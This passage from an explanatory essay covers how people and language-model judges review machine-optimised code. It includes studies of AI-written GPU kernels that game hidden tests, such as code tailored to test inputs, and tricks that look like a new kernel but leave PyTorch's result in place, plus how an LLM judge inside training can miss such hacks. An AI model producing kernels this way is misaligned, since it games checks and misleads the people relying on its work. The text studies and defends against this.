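If Kutenin is right about the instructions that AlphaDev saved, minimisation would probably discard those savings too. The library would then have an ordinary sorting method with conditional moves, which is easier to explain and nearly as fast.

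### Disabling parts to find out what they do

A reviewer can also temporarily disable a part to learn what it does, as Thompson did with the cells of his circuit. In software, the reviewer might replace one calculation with a constant and see which tests fail. If only the tests with negative numbers fail, the calculation probably handles them.

Disabling one part at a time can mislead the reviewer when two parts do the same job. If a program checks an array position twice, disabling either check alone has no effect, so both look useless, but deleting both would remove the protection. To find such cases, the reviewer has to disable parts in pairs, which for 50 parts means 1,225 experiments instead of 50. The method also depends on the tests. If a part erases a secret key from memory, disabling it makes no test fail unless one of the tests examines that memory.

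For very short code, an exhaustive search can show whether any instruction is unnecessary. Mankowitz's group searched about 10³² programs, using shortcuts to exclude most of them, and found no correct routine of fewer than 17 instructions for sorting three numbers. AlphaDev's routine has 17, and none of them is unnecessary, because deleting an unnecessary one would leave a correct routine of 16. The search took more than three days, and the group considers it infeasible for four or more numbers.

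### Keeping a readable source

SLOTHY, the tool that Amazon's engineers used to reorder assembly code in s2n-bignum, avoids most of the problem by limiting what its solver may change. Amin Abdulrahman, Hanno Becker and colleagues designed it so programmers can write and maintain assembly in a logical order and have the solver reorder it for speed. The solver can also change which registers the instructions use and overlap successive iterations of a loop.

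Suppose the readable version loads x, doubles it, loads y and doubles that. The processor may have to wait after each load. SLOTHY can put both loads first, so that y is loading while the processor waits for x. To check the new order, a program draws an arrow from each instruction to every later one that uses its result. In both versions here, the arrows run from each load to the corresponding doubling. If the two diagrams match, and reads and writes that might use the same memory cell stay in order, the new version computes the same values.

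People then review the readable version and don't need to follow the fast one. Because the search keeps every instruction, it cannot delete a safety check or the step that erases a key. It also cannot find improvements like AlphaDev's, which require a different set of instructions. The guarantee covers computed values but not power use. In masked code, a new instruction order might place two shares of a secret in the same register one after the other, and the resulting change in power draw could reveal the secret.

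### How well people understand such code

Two controlled experiments tested people's understanding of similar kinds of code. One, which Qi's group discussed, was about maintaining GenProg's patches. Zachary Fry, Bryan Landau and Westley Weimer ran it in 2012 with more than 150 people and 40 patches for 32 real faults. GenProg's patches had an advantage over human-written ones only when an automatically generated description accompanied them.

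In 2016, Khaled Yakdan and colleagues had participants analyse real malware using decompilers, which reconstruct something like source code from machine instructions. Participants solved three times as many tasks with a decompiler designed for readability as with the leading commercial one.

Both results suggest that presentation makes a large difference. But neither experiment used code that a search had optimised for speed. GenProg's patches were mostly small, and understanding what a patch does is easier than noticing that it is wrong. The experiments therefore give little idea of how many faults a reviewer would find in a few hundred optimised instructions.

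### Two language models judge 453 kernels

Language models can read far more code than people can. For KernelBench-Verified, Zhang and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 examine 453 kernels that had passed the hidden tests and ran faster than PyTorch. Each model received the PyTorch program, the kernel's source code and the measured gains in speed and memory. It was asked whether the kernel was correct for any input, not only for those in the tests.

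| Flagged by | Kernels | What Zhang and colleagues concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges | 6 | Four exploits and two false alarms |
| Claude only | 8 | Incorrect simplifications whose errors stayed within the tolerance |
| GPT-5.5 only | 34 | Mostly differences in rare cases, such as invalid numbers |
| Neither judge | 405 | Legitimate, according to both judges |

The judges gave the same verdict on 91 per cent of the kernels. However, both considered nearly every kernel legitimate, so they would have agreed on about 89 per cent even if the same numbers of flags had been placed at random. Of the 48 kernels that at least one judge flagged, both flagged only six. The human reviewers in Li's audit often disagreed too, but their sample contained many more defective candidates.

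Both false alarms concerned kernels with fixed loop lengths. One handled exactly 64 channels, the number the task specified. The judges flagged it because it would fail with more channels, but the benchmark permits kernels written for one size. The judges applied a stricter specification than the benchmark's because they were asked about arbitrary inputs.

Two of the four exploits were the hinge loss kernel that used the wrong targets and the running product that stopped at zero. Another was a kernel from Gemini 3 Flash that had to scale a long vector to length 1. The vector consisted of 32 pieces that normally had length 1 each, so the kernel divided by √32 instead of measuring the vector's length. If one piece is empty, which never happened with the random test inputs, the true length is √31 and the result is 1.6 per cent too short.

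The last exploit is debatable, and Zhang's group itself calls it borderline. A neural network in the benchmark starts with random internal values, but Claude Sonnet's kernel started with zeros. After 512 steps the starting values hardly affect the output, so the difference stayed within the tolerance. The kernel was only 2 per cent faster.

A model can also reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. Claude argued that the running-product kernel would leave zeros at the end of a row even if the product never reached zero. The source code shows that this is false, because the loop stops only at zero. GPT-5.5 gave the right reason, which applies only to rows where an infinity or invalid number comes after the product reaches zero. Anyone acting on a model's objection should therefore first ask for an input that exposes the fault and run the kernel on it.

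Requiring both judges to agree reduced false alarms, but it also excluded the eight kernels that only Claude had flagged. Zhang and colleagues describe these as incorrect but do not count them as exploits. Including them brings the total to at least 12 incorrect kernels out of 453, or 2.6 per cent instead of the reported 0.9. The true figure may be higher. The group reports a manual review of only the six kernels that both judges flagged, so the experiment cannot show how many faults both models missed.

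Zhang's group then removed the test inputs and exact dimensions from the prompts for the four affected problems and had the models write new kernels. None of the four exploits reappeared. The result is plausible, since a model cannot tailor code to inputs it does not know. But the group did not report how often the exploits reappear when models write new kernels from the original prompts, and four problems are a small sample.

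### Similar-looking programs

Judging whether two programs are equivalent is difficult for language models even when nobody is trying to exploit a test. EquiBench, a benchmark that Anjiang Wei and colleagues published in 2025, contains 2,400 pairs of programs, some of them from a superoptimiser. Half the pairs are equivalent, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. In the two hardest categories, the highest scores among 19 models were 63.8 and 76.2 per cent.

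Models have improved considerably since then, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The tested models often relied on how similar two programs looked, and current models may still make this kind of mistake. Similarity is a poor guide for machine-optimised code, because a correct version may look nothing like its source and a faulty one may differ from it by a single character.

### A judge inside the training loop

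A language model can also review candidates during a search or training run. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, trained GPT-5 to write faster kernels and used another copy of GPT-5 to detect reward hacking. A simpler program first followed the code from its starting point and checked that it referred to at least one new kernel, which caught kernels that the model defined but never referred to again.

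The simpler check misses kernels that appear in the code but do not affect its output. In one example, the code chooses between PyTorch's version and the new kernel, but the condition always selects PyTorch's. In others, the new kernel only adds zeros, or the program ignores its result. The judge receives a list of such tricks and can also report ones that are not on it.

Like any checker that a search consults repeatedly, the judge becomes part of the fitness function, so training makes any trick it misses more common. Using the same model to write and judge the code may add to the risk, because the judge could miss the same faults as the writer. Behavioural tests such as Li's, which replace a library's results with noise, do not depend on how convincing the source code looks. People could also read a random sample of the kernels that the judge accepts to estimate how many faults it misses.
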